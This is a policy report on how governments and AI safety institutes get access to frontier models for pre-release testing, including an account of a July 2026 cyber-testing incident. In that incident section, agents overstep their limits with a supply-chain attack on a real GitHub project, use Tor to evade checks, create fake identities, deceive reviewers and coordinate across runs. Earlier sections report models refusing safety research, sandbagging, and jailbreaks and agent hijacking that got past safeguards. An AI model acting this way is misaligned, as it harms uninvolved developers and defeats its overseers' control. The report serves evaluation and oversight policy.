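| UK and Anthropic, February 2025 | Yes (UK government) | None; continued research with UK AISI on capabilities and security risks | No end date | No |
| UK and OpenAI, July 2025 | Yes (UK government) | None; work with UK AISI "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information | No end date | No |
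| UK and Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Yes (UK government) | "Priority technical access" to frontier models | 36 months | No |
| US with OpenAI and with Anthropic, August 2024 | No; press release only (NIST) | Major new models before and after release | Not public; since renegotiated | Probably not |
| US with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, May 2026 | No; press release only (NIST) | Evaluation before release and assessment afterwards | Not public | Not public |
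| Australia and Anthropic, April 2026 | Yes (Australian Government) | None; "technical exchanges and collaborations" | No end date | No |

The British entries in the table come from the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), its *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) and the Google DeepMind text. UK AISI tested models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, so Britain did have access to them, even though the table may suggest otherwise. UK AISI had also been working with Google DeepMind for about two years when that company's memorandum was signed. The memorandums are better understood as political documents that accompany a working relationship, so copying their wording would not give Australia the same access.

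A press release is no substitute for the text of an agreement, because each side tends to describe the part it likes. When NIST announced its agreement with Microsoft, the first thing it promised was pre-deployment evaluation. Microsoft's announcement is mainly about improving test methods and never mentions testing before release. Microsoft likewise describes its parallel agreement with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) as covering research into dangerous capabilities, safeguards and how chatbots deal with users in sensitive situations. AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* describes that agreement in much the same terms.

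### The 2024 dispute over British access

Missing terms caused trouble in Britain early on. A week after the Bletchley summit, the government told Parliament that it had secured "an agreement on Government-led testing pre-deployment of the models" and called this "truly a game changer" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit*, 2023). The summit's own statement was much weaker.

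The companies soon asked for details of what they had agreed to, including how long the tests would take and what would happen if the institute found a fault, according to a Financial Times report that China Daily relayed in February 2024. People close to the companies stressed that the tests could not legally oblige them to change or delay a product. The government replied that it would share findings with developers "as appropriate" and expected them to act on any risks before launch. MSPoweruser's *Tech giants like Microsoft, OpenAI want clearer rules for AI models* reported that Google DeepMind said it was working with the institute on robust evaluations and best practice, while OpenAI and Meta declined to comment.

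On 17 April Greg Clark, chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee, asked the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, whether the institute had received the new models that developers were about to release, and whether developers had made the changes it requested. Donelan replied that the institute was testing models before and after deployment, "in line with the agreement we made at Bletchley Park". She would not name the models because the information was "highly commercially sensitive", according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2024). She did not say whether developers had made the requested changes, only that the government expected "relevant action" where it found risks.

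A month later the Ada Lovelace Institute cited recent reports that three of the four major developers had failed to give UK AISI the access it had requested to their latest models. Clark's committee said it was concerned by similar reports by Politico, which it said would undermine UK AISI's mission if true. The committee asked the government to list the models that UK AISI had tested before release, summarise the findings and disclose any changes that developers had made or refused. It also asked the government to name any company that had denied access and give the company's reasons, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*. The technology department did not respond when the magazine asked whether it had tested all the promised models.

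The government's formal reply appeared on 10 January 2025, after a change of government, as the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *1st Special Report* (2025). The law firm Wiggin summarised it as confirming that work was continuing on "securing access agreements" with developers for testing before and after deployment. Britain was therefore still negotiating the terms of access more than a year after Bletchley, although ministers had presented the matter as settled.

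The press accounts were probably right that access was patchy. Donelan's answer is compatible with testing only one unreleased model, and the government would have had some reason to publicise a good record. It is harder to say that the companies broke a promise. The committee thought a refusal would contravene the "reported agreement" at Bletchley, but nobody could point to a clause that defined the models, the deadline or the kind of access. Without those terms, a company could believe it was cooperating while the institute believed it was being stalled.

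### What voluntary agreements have produced

Critics of voluntary agreements could conclude from this episode that access means little unless a regulator has the legal power to keep a product off the market. The Ada Lovelace Institute made this argument about testing regimes. If it also held for access, non-binding agreements should lead to few tests and no changes.

UK AISI tested more than 30 models in its first two years, in voluntary collaboration with developers, Narayan told Parliament in October 2025 (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025)). CAISI had carried out more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased advanced models, according to NIST. NIST (2025) also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic made concrete security improvements as a result of the two institutes' tests.

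Both totals include tests after release, some of which an institute could have run without the developer's help. More importantly, governments publish the number of tests they have completed but not the number of requests that developers have refused. Without the second number, readers can't tell whether 40 evaluations came from 45 requests or from 200. In 2024 the committee asked for this information, and in January 2026 Narayan was still declining to provide it.

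Even so, companies that could have refused have repeatedly provided their models, partly out of self-interest. Microsoft said that testing for national security risks depends on expertise "uniquely held" by the institutes and the agencies they work with. A developer gets a free examination by specialists it could not easily hire, and some protection from the accusation that it released a dangerous product without consulting anyone. Companies also have reason to cooperate if they hope to sell to the government or fear legislation.

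These incentives are real, but they can change quickly. The week before ITPro's report on Mythos 5.1, UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, according to the Cabinet Office. ITPro described Anthropic's decision as the first time the company had left the institute out of pre-release testing of its models. If so, either Anthropic was the one developer that cooperated in 2024, or the reports from that year were wrong. Two companies with similarly weak memorandums treated the same institute differently within about a week, and Britain had no contractual grounds for complaint against either.

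The US government was probably part of the reason. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until American officials had tested them, and that Anthropic appeared to have complied. By 12 October Narayan had announced that British access would continue. When pressed on whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to Stan (2026) in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*.

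A binding contract would have given Britain only limited protection. Courts are slow, compensation would not make up for a missed test, and a careful developer would insist on an exception for orders from its own government. But the White House made a request, not an order, so a contractual duty to Britain would have given a company grounds to refuse that a memorandum did not provide.

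## What evaluators are given: from a chat interface to the model's weights

Neither Husic's description of Altman's offer nor the Google DeepMind memorandum specifies the level of access, which can range from an account on the developer's website to a view of the model's internal calculations.

### The levels of access

Researchers usually divide access into black-box, grey-box and white-box, where evaluators see none, some or all of the model's internals. These labels are too coarse for an agreement, because black-box access can mean either the public product or a version with its safeguards off. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) breaks each category into specific permissions, and the table below mostly follows its order. Developers can also mix levels, for instance by allowing fine-tuning (extra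 training on new examples) while hiding the output probabilities.

| What the evaluator gets | Question it helps to answer | Main cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What can an ordinary user get the released product to do? | Almost none |
| Early interface with higher usage limits | What will the product do once it is released, and how reliably? | Staff time; news of the product may leak |
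| Safeguards-off model | What can the model do when nothing makes it refuse? | A tester or thief could misuse it |
| Visible reasoning text | Did the model fail at the task or hold back? | Competitors could use the text to train a copy |
| Output probabilities | How likely is an answer that rarely appears? | Reveals details of the model's design |
| Fine-tuning | What could the model do after a little more training? | Methods for removing safeguards may leak |
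| Internal activity | Does the model hold knowledge that its answers do not show? | Could help somebody reconstruct parts of the model |
| Weights | The same questions, without the developer seeing the tests | Theft of the whole model |

### Judging a dangerous scientific ability

Suppose an institute wants to know whether a new model could guide an untrained person through dangerous biology lab work. A tester asks the public product for help and gets a refusal.

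That refusal has at least four possible explanations. The model may lack the knowledge, or the developer may have trained it to decline such requests. The system prompt, hidden instructions that the company places before each conversation, may forbid the topic. Or a classifier, a separate program that screens inputs and outputs, may have blocked a correct answer. Only a lack of knowledge would make the model itself harmless, since a determined user might get round the other obstacles and someone who stole the model could remove them. The refusal is decent evidence that the product withstands a casual attempt, but very weak evidence about the model's ability.

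Public products cap how much a customer can use them, and Charnock and colleagues point out that these caps may prevent testers from collecting enough results for a reliable estimate. Early access to an interface with higher limits lets testers run each task hundreds of times and report before release. But if the model refuses every time, they still do not know what it would otherwise have answered.

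A safeguards-off model removes most of that uncertainty. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI invited a panel of specialists to try their own biology scenarios on a version that answered any request. The specialists scored how useful the guidance was and how much closer it would bring a novice to doing the work competently, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). If the guidance is correct and detailed, the institute has established that the model has the knowledge and may not need deeper access. If the guidance is poor, the institute still has to find out why.

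Reasoning text, the intermediate steps that many models write out before they answer, can help here. Developers often show customers only a summary of it. In the laboratory example, the full text might show that the model worked out the right step and then left it out, or that it confused two procedures. Leaving out a known step would be a sign of sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming in a test. OpenAI has given several outside organisations this text for that reason. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, says in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave it this text for their most capable internal models in early 2026. But the written reasoning is not always a faithful record of how a model reached its answer, so finding no sign of sandbagging in the text is weaker evidence than finding one.

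Output probabilities help testers find answers that appear rarely. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it calculates a probability for every token it could write next. A tester who cannot see these probabilities has to estimate them by asking the same question repeatedly. If the model names the right procedure once in 200 attempts, a tester who asks 20 times has about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing it (0.995²⁰ ≈ 0.90). A tester who can see the probabilities may be able to read the rate directly. Rare answers matter because a product with millions of users will produce one-in-200 answers many times a day. The advantage is smaller for long tasks, where a good answer can be written in many ways.

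Fine-tuning lets testers look for abilities that ordinary questions do not bring out. Developers often train a model to avoid a subject without removing the underlying knowledge, and a little further training can undo this. If the model then performs well, testers have a more realistic upper limit on what it could do if misused. However, the extra training may have taught the model the ability rather than uncovered it. Good performance after training on a handful of general examples, rather than thousands of specialised ones, would suggest that the knowledge was already there. The distinction matters less for an open-weight model because anyone can do the same training.

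Outsiders can sometimes review a developer's fine-tuning experiments instead of running their own. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it to estimate the worst a malicious user could achieve, and asked outside assessors to review the methods and results over several weeks. OpenAI said few organisations outside the major laboratories had the infrastructure to repeat the experiment. It changed the fine-tuning process in response to the assessors' comments and published its reasons for rejecting some recommendations. A small institute could do a review like this, but it would be relying on data from the company it was checking.

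With access to internal activity, testers can examine the numbers the model produces while processing a question. They might give it two laboratory protocols, one with a deliberate error, and train a small program called a probe to tell from those numbers which protocol the model was processing. If the probe succeeds when the model's answer is that the protocols are the same, that answer is hard to believe. But success does not prove that the model has the dangerous ability to guide a novice past the error, because that is harder than recognising it. If the probe fails, the case that the model lacks the knowledge is stronger, though the testers may have looked in the wrong part of the model.

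For most purposes, a government gains little from having its own copy of the weights, which are the most sensitive thing a developer has. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) compared the techniques available at each level of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They found that a sufficiently flexible remote connection would allow every test of the model that full white-box access allows, and would prevent only copying the weights. An institute might still want its own copy so that it could ask classified questions about weapons without the developer seeing them.

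In the example, a single success can show that a model has an ability, but evaluators need to see failures at several levels of access to show that it lacks one. An institute with shallow access can therefore confidently warn that a model is dangerous, but it should be much more careful about declaring a model safe.

### Information about the model

Evaluators cannot answer some questions by testing the model alone. For these, they need what Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box" access, which includes training data, documentation, code and the findings of the developer's own evaluations.

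In the laboratory example, testers would want to know whether the developer had removed certain subjects from the training data, and how much of that material remained. They could then decide where to look and judge whether the developer should have expected a poor result. Developers guard these details closely because a competitor could copy how they select and prepare data. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a developer could start with a list of the topics it excluded and the sensitive subjects it included, then add proportions, and finally give a full breakdown. They found no frontier company that appeared to have gone beyond the first stage.

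The developer's own test results help evaluators avoid duplicating work and notice when the two teams' findings disagree. A company can share these results in full or only confirm that nothing in them contradicts the evaluators' findings, as OpenAI once did for METR. A confirmation takes the company almost no effort, but the evaluators have to trust it. Complete transcripts are far more useful for checking a safety claim, but in a biology evaluation they might contain hazardous information that the evaluators would then have to protect.

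Evaluators can also ask for details of the safeguards. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic have given the British and American institutes several versions of their classifiers, along with information on how the safeguards work and their known weaknesses. This material helps testers focus on likely faults instead of searching at random, but it would also help an attacker who obtained it.

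By talking with staff, evaluators can learn things nobody wrote down, such as which result worried the team or why it abandoned a test. The main burden on the company is staff time, though an employee may let slip a trade secret or feel unable to speak freely. Written questions are a less demanding substitute. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assessed part of an Anthropic risk report, drew on answers to more than two dozen questions, a draft internal review, and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of the report.

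### The case for going beyond black-box access

The argument began with researchers' practical complaints. For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), Bucknall and Trager reviewed published research and interviewed AI researchers about what they needed from closed models. Some had dropped projects because they could not get suitable access. Others could measure a model's behavior but not explain it, because they knew too little about how the developer had built the model.

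Bucknall and Trager recommended structured access, in which a developer lets outsiders use a model through a controlled connection that prevents them from copying it or using it harmfully. They proposed that developers build "research APIs" (an API is a connection through which one program uses another) to give trusted researchers output probabilities, fine-tuning and more information about each model. Developers would also keep old versions available so that others could repeat an experiment. But they found that many evaluations at the time required only sending prompts and reading replies, preferably after some fine-tuning, and that deeper access was essential mainly for interpretability, the study of how a model produces its output.

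Three months later, Casper and colleagues made a more forceful case about the limits of black-box testing. A model accepts so many possible inputs that black-box testers can try only a tiny fraction, and the results depend on what the testers think to ask. They cannot test a classifier separately from the model behind it. When they find a fault, they often cannot tell what caused it, which makes the fault harder to fix.

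One of their examples concerns an auditor who wants to know whether a model flatters users by changing its answers to suit their politics. With black-box access, the auditor can compare many conversations and report finding no such pattern. With white-box access, the auditor can check whether the model's internal activity distinguishes between conservative and liberal users. If it does not, that is better evidence that the model will not pander to them.

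Casper and colleagues also argue, correctly, that no finite number of questions can prove a model free of a fault without further assumptions. In practice, white-box access cannot prove this either, and they acknowledge that nobody had worked out how to analyse a large model thoroughly. But white-box access lets testers look for the same fault in several different ways, so they are less likely to miss it altogether.

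*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) sets out advantages of black-box tests, which do not depend on how a model works inside and which measure how the system will behave when people use it. The first advantage is particularly important to an institute that compares models from several developers, because it can give every model the same questions but would have to build a new probe for each one. The paper treats black-box access as the minimum an audit needs and discusses when auditors need more. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' position, because black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient.

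Later experiments have strengthened the case for deeper access. Charnock and colleagues cite 2025 tests by Che, Hofstätter and their respective colleagues, which found that altering a model or its internal activity could uncover dangerous abilities that questions alone had missed. But the evidence on internal access comes from models with public weights. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried full white-box methods on a closed frontier model. The results probably carry over, because open and closed models work in broadly similar ways, but nobody had shown how much an evaluator would gain on the best closed models. Casper is one of Charnock's co-authors, so the 2026 paper is not an independent check on the 2024 argument.

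Charnock and colleagues' more practical proposal is to match the depth of access to the risk. For a minor update or a low-risk model, they recommend black-box access, including to the model's reasoning text and to versions with safeguards off. For a significant jump in ability, they add fine-tuning, output probabilities and the classifiers' responses, which they consider "clearly within reach" for developers now. They reserve full access to internal activity for the largest jumps, or for cases where the release decision depends on the result. This is a sensible way to write an agreement, because a developer is more likely to accept deep access for one model in ten than for every update. Evaluators would also avoid requesting access they have no time to use, since some get a week or less with a new model.

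Evaluation awareness has since provided another argument for giving evaluators access to a model's internals. If a model recognises a test and behaves differently, asking it more questions will not make the results reliable. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, lists this among the limits of testing a finished model. It also argues that some of the worst risks may arise when a developer uses a model internally, long before release, and that many depend on the company's own monitoring and controls. Deeper access to the finished model would not address either problem, because the evaluator would still arrive too late and see too little of the company. Apollo has a commercial interest in longer and deeper engagements, but its point about timing is sound.

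### Theft, leaks and trade secrets

Developers have resisted deep access for years. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its AI law, Google claimed that there would "always be better methods" of checking a system than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. The security objections are more serious, because an evaluator, or somebody who steals an evaluator's password, could take the weights, learn how to defeat the safeguards or use an unrestricted model to commit a crime.

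Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) catalogued these risks in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, with support from Google. Their nearest precedent is from February 2023, when Meta gave approved outside researchers its LLaMA model without adequately restricting access. The full model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. In another case, attackers stole access credentials from a supplier whose chatbot many companies had connected to their customer databases, and used the credentials to take large amounts of data.

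The LLaMA leak is a good reason not to send weights to outsiders, but it says little against letting them study a model that stays on the developer's computers. Hurel and colleagues also see risks in shallow access, since somebody who can question a model often enough may be able to train an imitation from its answers. They conclude that developers should fit the protections to the type of access, which is more useful than a blanket refusal. Their study covers private evaluators but not government regulators. A state institute may have better security than a small company, but it is also a more attractive target for foreign spies.

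Secure remote access is the most flexible way to meet these objections. The developer keeps the weights on its own servers and lets evaluators send instructions to run there, including some that use the model's internal activity. In one version, evaluators write their tests on a mock model and then submit them to run on the real one. The connection still needs careful design, because output probabilities can reveal a model's size and some of its structure. Casper and colleagues also warn that some combinations of internal measurements could let an evaluator reconstruct parts of the weights. They suggest a process in which developers can object to a particular request and have someone adjudicate the objection.

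Remote access can also expose the institute's secrets, because the developer can see which tests it runs. Secure enclaves, which are protected computing environments, could in principle hide the weights from the tester and the test questions from the developer. Charnock and colleagues say these enclaves are not yet efficient enough to rely on for large-scale work.

Evaluators can instead work at the developer's premises, on its machines and under supervision. Casper and colleagues cite the precedent of nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. On-site work allows deeper access with less risk that files will leave the building, but it is expensive. Australia's institute would have to post staff to California for weeks or months at a time.

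Neither arrangement stops evaluators from remembering what they saw. Somebody who reviews several developers could carry know-how from one to the next without copying any files. Confidentiality agreements and limits on changing jobs help, as they do in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues note that developers already run this risk with their own employees, whom competitors regularly try to recruit. In 2025 US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems. Trade secrecy is therefore a reason to choose evaluators carefully and bind them by contract. But companies already trust thousands of employees with such secrets, so they cannot easily object to sharing them with six more people.

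### Embedded evaluators in late 2026

Two developers have recently allowed private evaluators to work inside their companies, which goes further than anything in the published government memorandums. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. The team's six members received company equipment and workspace and could use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

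Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some evidence about safety would help malicious actors or competitors if the company published it, so evaluators would study it in private and publish their reasoned conclusions. Anthropic cannot veto those conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

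A developer's power to redact can greatly limit the evidence an evaluator publishes. On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, from which Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers.

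METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them. It used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This protection is valuable because readers know how much they are taking on trust. They still cannot check the reasoning, though, and METR said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw the same material might have reached a different conclusion.

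OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Altman had pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-level access. On 16 November the company announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a research organisation) and Goodfire (a company that studies the internal workings of models). Each agreement has a defined scope. Transluce's staff will spend six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's internal evaluations detect deception and similar behaviour, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a broader project, in which six people will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert human control during training, testing or internal use.

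NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the programme as much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the AI commentator Mowshowitz agreed that it did not meet the pledge, but welcomed the choice of partners and OpenAI's decision to act without being forced to. The criticism that the programme falls short of the pledge is fair, but the evaluators may still learn a good deal, because Apollo's project covers the early stages that a test of the finished model would miss. The greater weakness of an agreed scope is that evaluators may have no right to follow a worrying lead into another part of the company.

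The publication terms have improved. In the contract excerpts that OpenAI released in November 2025, outside assessors needed written approval before publishing their work, and anything an unreleased model produced counted as confidential. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, assessors now publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Apollo also secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI's protocols cover discussions with employees, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. These provisions are particularly relevant to METR, which now works inside two competing companies.

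Governments could ask for similar terms, and the right to disclose that a company has withheld evidence would place little burden on a developer. Embedding staff would be harder for a small institute than for METR. Australia would probably do better to start with remote access to a model with its safeguards turned off, the model's reasoning text, and written answers from the developer's staff. Together, these could settle many of the questions in the laboratory example without the developer handing over the weights.

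## How a pre-release test runs and what tests have found

The American and British institutes published their first detailed accounts of pre-release testing in November and December 2024. The accounts covered joint tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then of OpenAI's o1. Later tests have been more ambitious, and one went badly wrong in July 2026, but the basic steps are much the same.

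### The steps of a test

A test begins when the developer tells the institute about a coming model and its expected launch date. The testers need this notice to free up staff and computers. None of the published memorandums sets a notice period, so the testers have to plan backwards from a launch date that the company controls.

They then choose which risks to examine, because they cannot cover everything. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the two institutes chose biology, cyber attacks, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. For o1, they tested the first three but not the safeguards, so their report does not show how easily a user might get round o1's refusals.

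Setting up the model takes little work if the test is a list of questions, but much more for a cyber test. Engineers build a cyber range, a simulated computer network for the model to attack, and connect the model to it as an agent that can type commands and read the results. They also limit how much text the agent may produce. On a long task the agent's working memory fills up, so the software periodically replaces the record of earlier work with a summary, a process called compaction.

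Testers next try to draw out the model's full abilities, a step called elicitation, often using a version with its safeguards turned off. The American testers found that o1 made mistakes when it called tools and formatted its output. They rewrote their prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors, but warned that a version of o1 better suited to using tools might have scored higher. A test score is therefore closer to a minimum than to a full measure of what the model can do.

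Testers also need something to compare a score with, and both joint tests used existing models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The British testers also graded their cyber challenges by the human skill required, with one level set for a cyber security apprentice. Comparing a model with people makes the result much easier for a minister to understand, but testers have to find specialists and pay them to attempt the same tasks.

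During the analysis, testers read the records of individual runs, usually with software that helps find the important passages. They check whether the model failed because the task was broken, or succeeded in a way nobody intended. The testers then report to the developer, whose engineers try to reproduce and fix each fault. A good test includes a second attempt after the fix, because a close variant of a blocked attack can still work. The developer then decides whether to release the model.

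In July 2026, the international network of institutes to which Australia belongs completed its first guidance on evaluation best practice, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

### The first joint tests

The American testers found that the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 32.5 per cent of 40 public cyber challenges, one fewer than the best existing model they tried, which solved 35 per cent. A month later, o1 solved 45 per cent of the same set, including three cryptography problems that none of the comparison models had solved.

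Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 36 per cent of the British institute's apprentice-level challenges, ahead of the best comparison model at 29 per cent. In the later test o1 also solved 36 per cent, but the best comparison model solved 46 per cent. A government that saw only the American results would have thought o1 the strongest model yet at cyber attacks, though its British results were unremarkable. This is a good reason to have more than one institute, provided that they don't all use the same questions.

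Both institutes also got past most of the safeguards they tested in Claude 3.5 Sonnet with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model ignore its rules. Some of the jailbreaks were already public. The testers noted that earlier research had found similar weaknesses in other companies' models.

The institutes called their findings preliminary because their time and resources were limited. The description was fair, since they had shown only roughly how the two models compared with their predecessors on a few sets of tasks, and had not tried to decide whether either model was safe to release.

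### Flaws found and fixed

Some of the most useful results have been specific faults that a company could fix. In 2025 CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a web browser for its user, and later attacked the released version. Its testers found two security flaws. An attacker who combined them with a method of hijacking the agent's instructions could take control of the agent's session and act as the user on websites where the user had logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

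UK AISI looked for ways round OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and sent the company more than a dozen reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing its software and to others by retraining the classifiers that screen conversations. Both institutes did similar work on Anthropic's classifiers. Their testers got past them by disguising harmful requests or by making it appear that someone had already approved them, and Anthropic redesigned part of its defences as a result. The two companies described this work themselves in September 2025, so the account probably favours them, but neither had an obvious reason to invent flaws in its own products.

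The ChatGPT Agent case is a mild argument against judging access only by whether it comes before launch. CAISI found the flaws after release, using what it had learned about the design before launch. Its testers and OpenAI's engineers already knew one another, which presumably helped get the flaws fixed quickly.

UK AISI has also tested whether models work against their operators when they have the opportunity. It tested three Anthropic models, including a pre-release snapshot of Opus 4.5, in simulations of work inside an AI company and found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research. Two of the models often refused to help with that research, which is inconvenient but much easier to notice than sabotage.

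### The Mythos models

In April 2026 UK AISI reported that Mythos Preview, the first of Anthropic's Mythos models, was "a step up over previous frontier models", as quoted in MLex's *Claude Mythos a 'step up' from previous AI models, UK regulator finds*. The hardest part of the test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which the institute estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

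Ten attempts can show that a model is able to do something, but they give only a rough idea of how often it succeeds. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true rate from about 7 to 65 per cent. The simulated network also had no staff defending it, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected company.

A later version of Mythos passed all of UK AISI's cyberattack simulations, according to a headline in PulseAugur's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos passes UK AI Safety Institute cyberattack simulations*. Once a model passes every test, testers can't use those tests to find the limit of its ability or compare it with a stronger successor. UK AISI therefore had to build harder simulations, and it was comparing a new simulation with an old one when the July incident happened.

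### What a short test can rule out

Suppose that a model fails dangerously with probability p each time it attempts a task. The chance that it does not fail on one attempt is 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it never fails in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a failure has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring in each trial, testers who run 1,000 trials have only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it. They need about 30,000 trials for a 95 per cent chance.

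By the same formula, testers who see no failures in n trials can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below roughly 3 divided by n. A hundred trials without a failure therefore rule out a rate much above 3 per cent at that confidence level. After only ten, the rate could still be as high as about 26 per cent (the 3 divided by n estimate is less accurate for such small numbers). Short tests are therefore poor at ruling out rare behaviour, though they are good at measuring what a model does often.

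Running 30,000 trials may be feasible for short questions, but it usually isn't for agents, because their tasks have become so long. METR measures the length of task a model can handle with a time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR (2026) reported in November that the horizon had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. It was doubling about every 3.6 months.

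A model may finish a 27-hour task much faster than a person would, but the run can still take hours and produce a lot of text. If each run took eight hours and testers could manage 100 at once, 30,000 runs of one task would take 100 days. At $50 of computing per run, they would cost $1.5 million. Human comparison would also be expensive, because having three specialists attempt each of 50 such tasks would mean paying for more than two person-years of work. At METR's rate of growth, the tasks would need to be three times as long after six months.

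Testers can learn more from a small number of runs by starting each one at a risky moment, such as just after the agent has run out of legitimate options. This makes failure more likely in each run but doesn't show how often a model would reach that point by itself. Some failures may also need more time than a short test allows. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a 24-hour review before wider internal use, and that the most worrying behaviour emerged only afterwards. The think tank concludes that developers should rely more on monitoring after deployment than on testing before it. That seems right for rare failures, but monitoring cannot undo the first serious failure.

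### The July 2026 incident

In late July 2026, UK AISI ran a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models, using an existing cyber range and a new one. It had given the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, this was standard practice in its cyber testing. Nobody had told the agents to use the internet only for downloads or not to deceive people.

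On 28 July the institute's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The testers found that an agent had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a website where programmers share and develop software. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert. They later counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in ten of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

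The worst case was an attempted supply-chain attack, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that the real target is expected to install. Mythos 5 had to break into a small test network, but its instructions wrongly ruled out the route the testers intended. After permitted methods failed, it found that a machine on the test network contacted GitHub and decided to put malware in a GitHub repository so that the machine might download it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). The repository belonged to developers who had nothing to do with the test.

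The agent opened a GitHub account, using Tor to get around the sign-up checks, and submitted its code. Posing as a person, it emailed the maintainers. In an isolated environment, an outside developer ran other code that the agent had uploaded and warned the maintainers that it was malicious. The agent then created a second identity to vouch for the change. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that when a reviewer objected, the agent called the problem an "honest mistake" and appeared to correct it while trying to add the malicious code again. The maintainers never accepted the code. The run ended only because the agent reached its text limit.

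AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases the margin between success and failure was narrow and depended on human vigilance. It responded quickly to the alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier, on 25 July. The alert came from general network monitoring after the agent happened to use Tor, and nobody was watching the runs themselves.

The faulty instructions only partly explain the agents' behavior. They made the task nearly impossible, and agents facing such tasks are more likely to look for forbidden ways to complete them. But the institute found that agents also acted this way in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

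Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, about one in five. If testers had done only ten runs, they would probably still have noticed something that common. The full campaign of fake identities appeared in only one run. If its true rate was 1 in 43, ten runs would have had about a 21 per cent chance of including it.

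Even that calculation assumes that the runs were independent, but they were not. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it left. Future testers will have to isolate runs from one another as well as from the internet, or one bad run can affect the statistics for the others.

### Why Mythos 5 kept going

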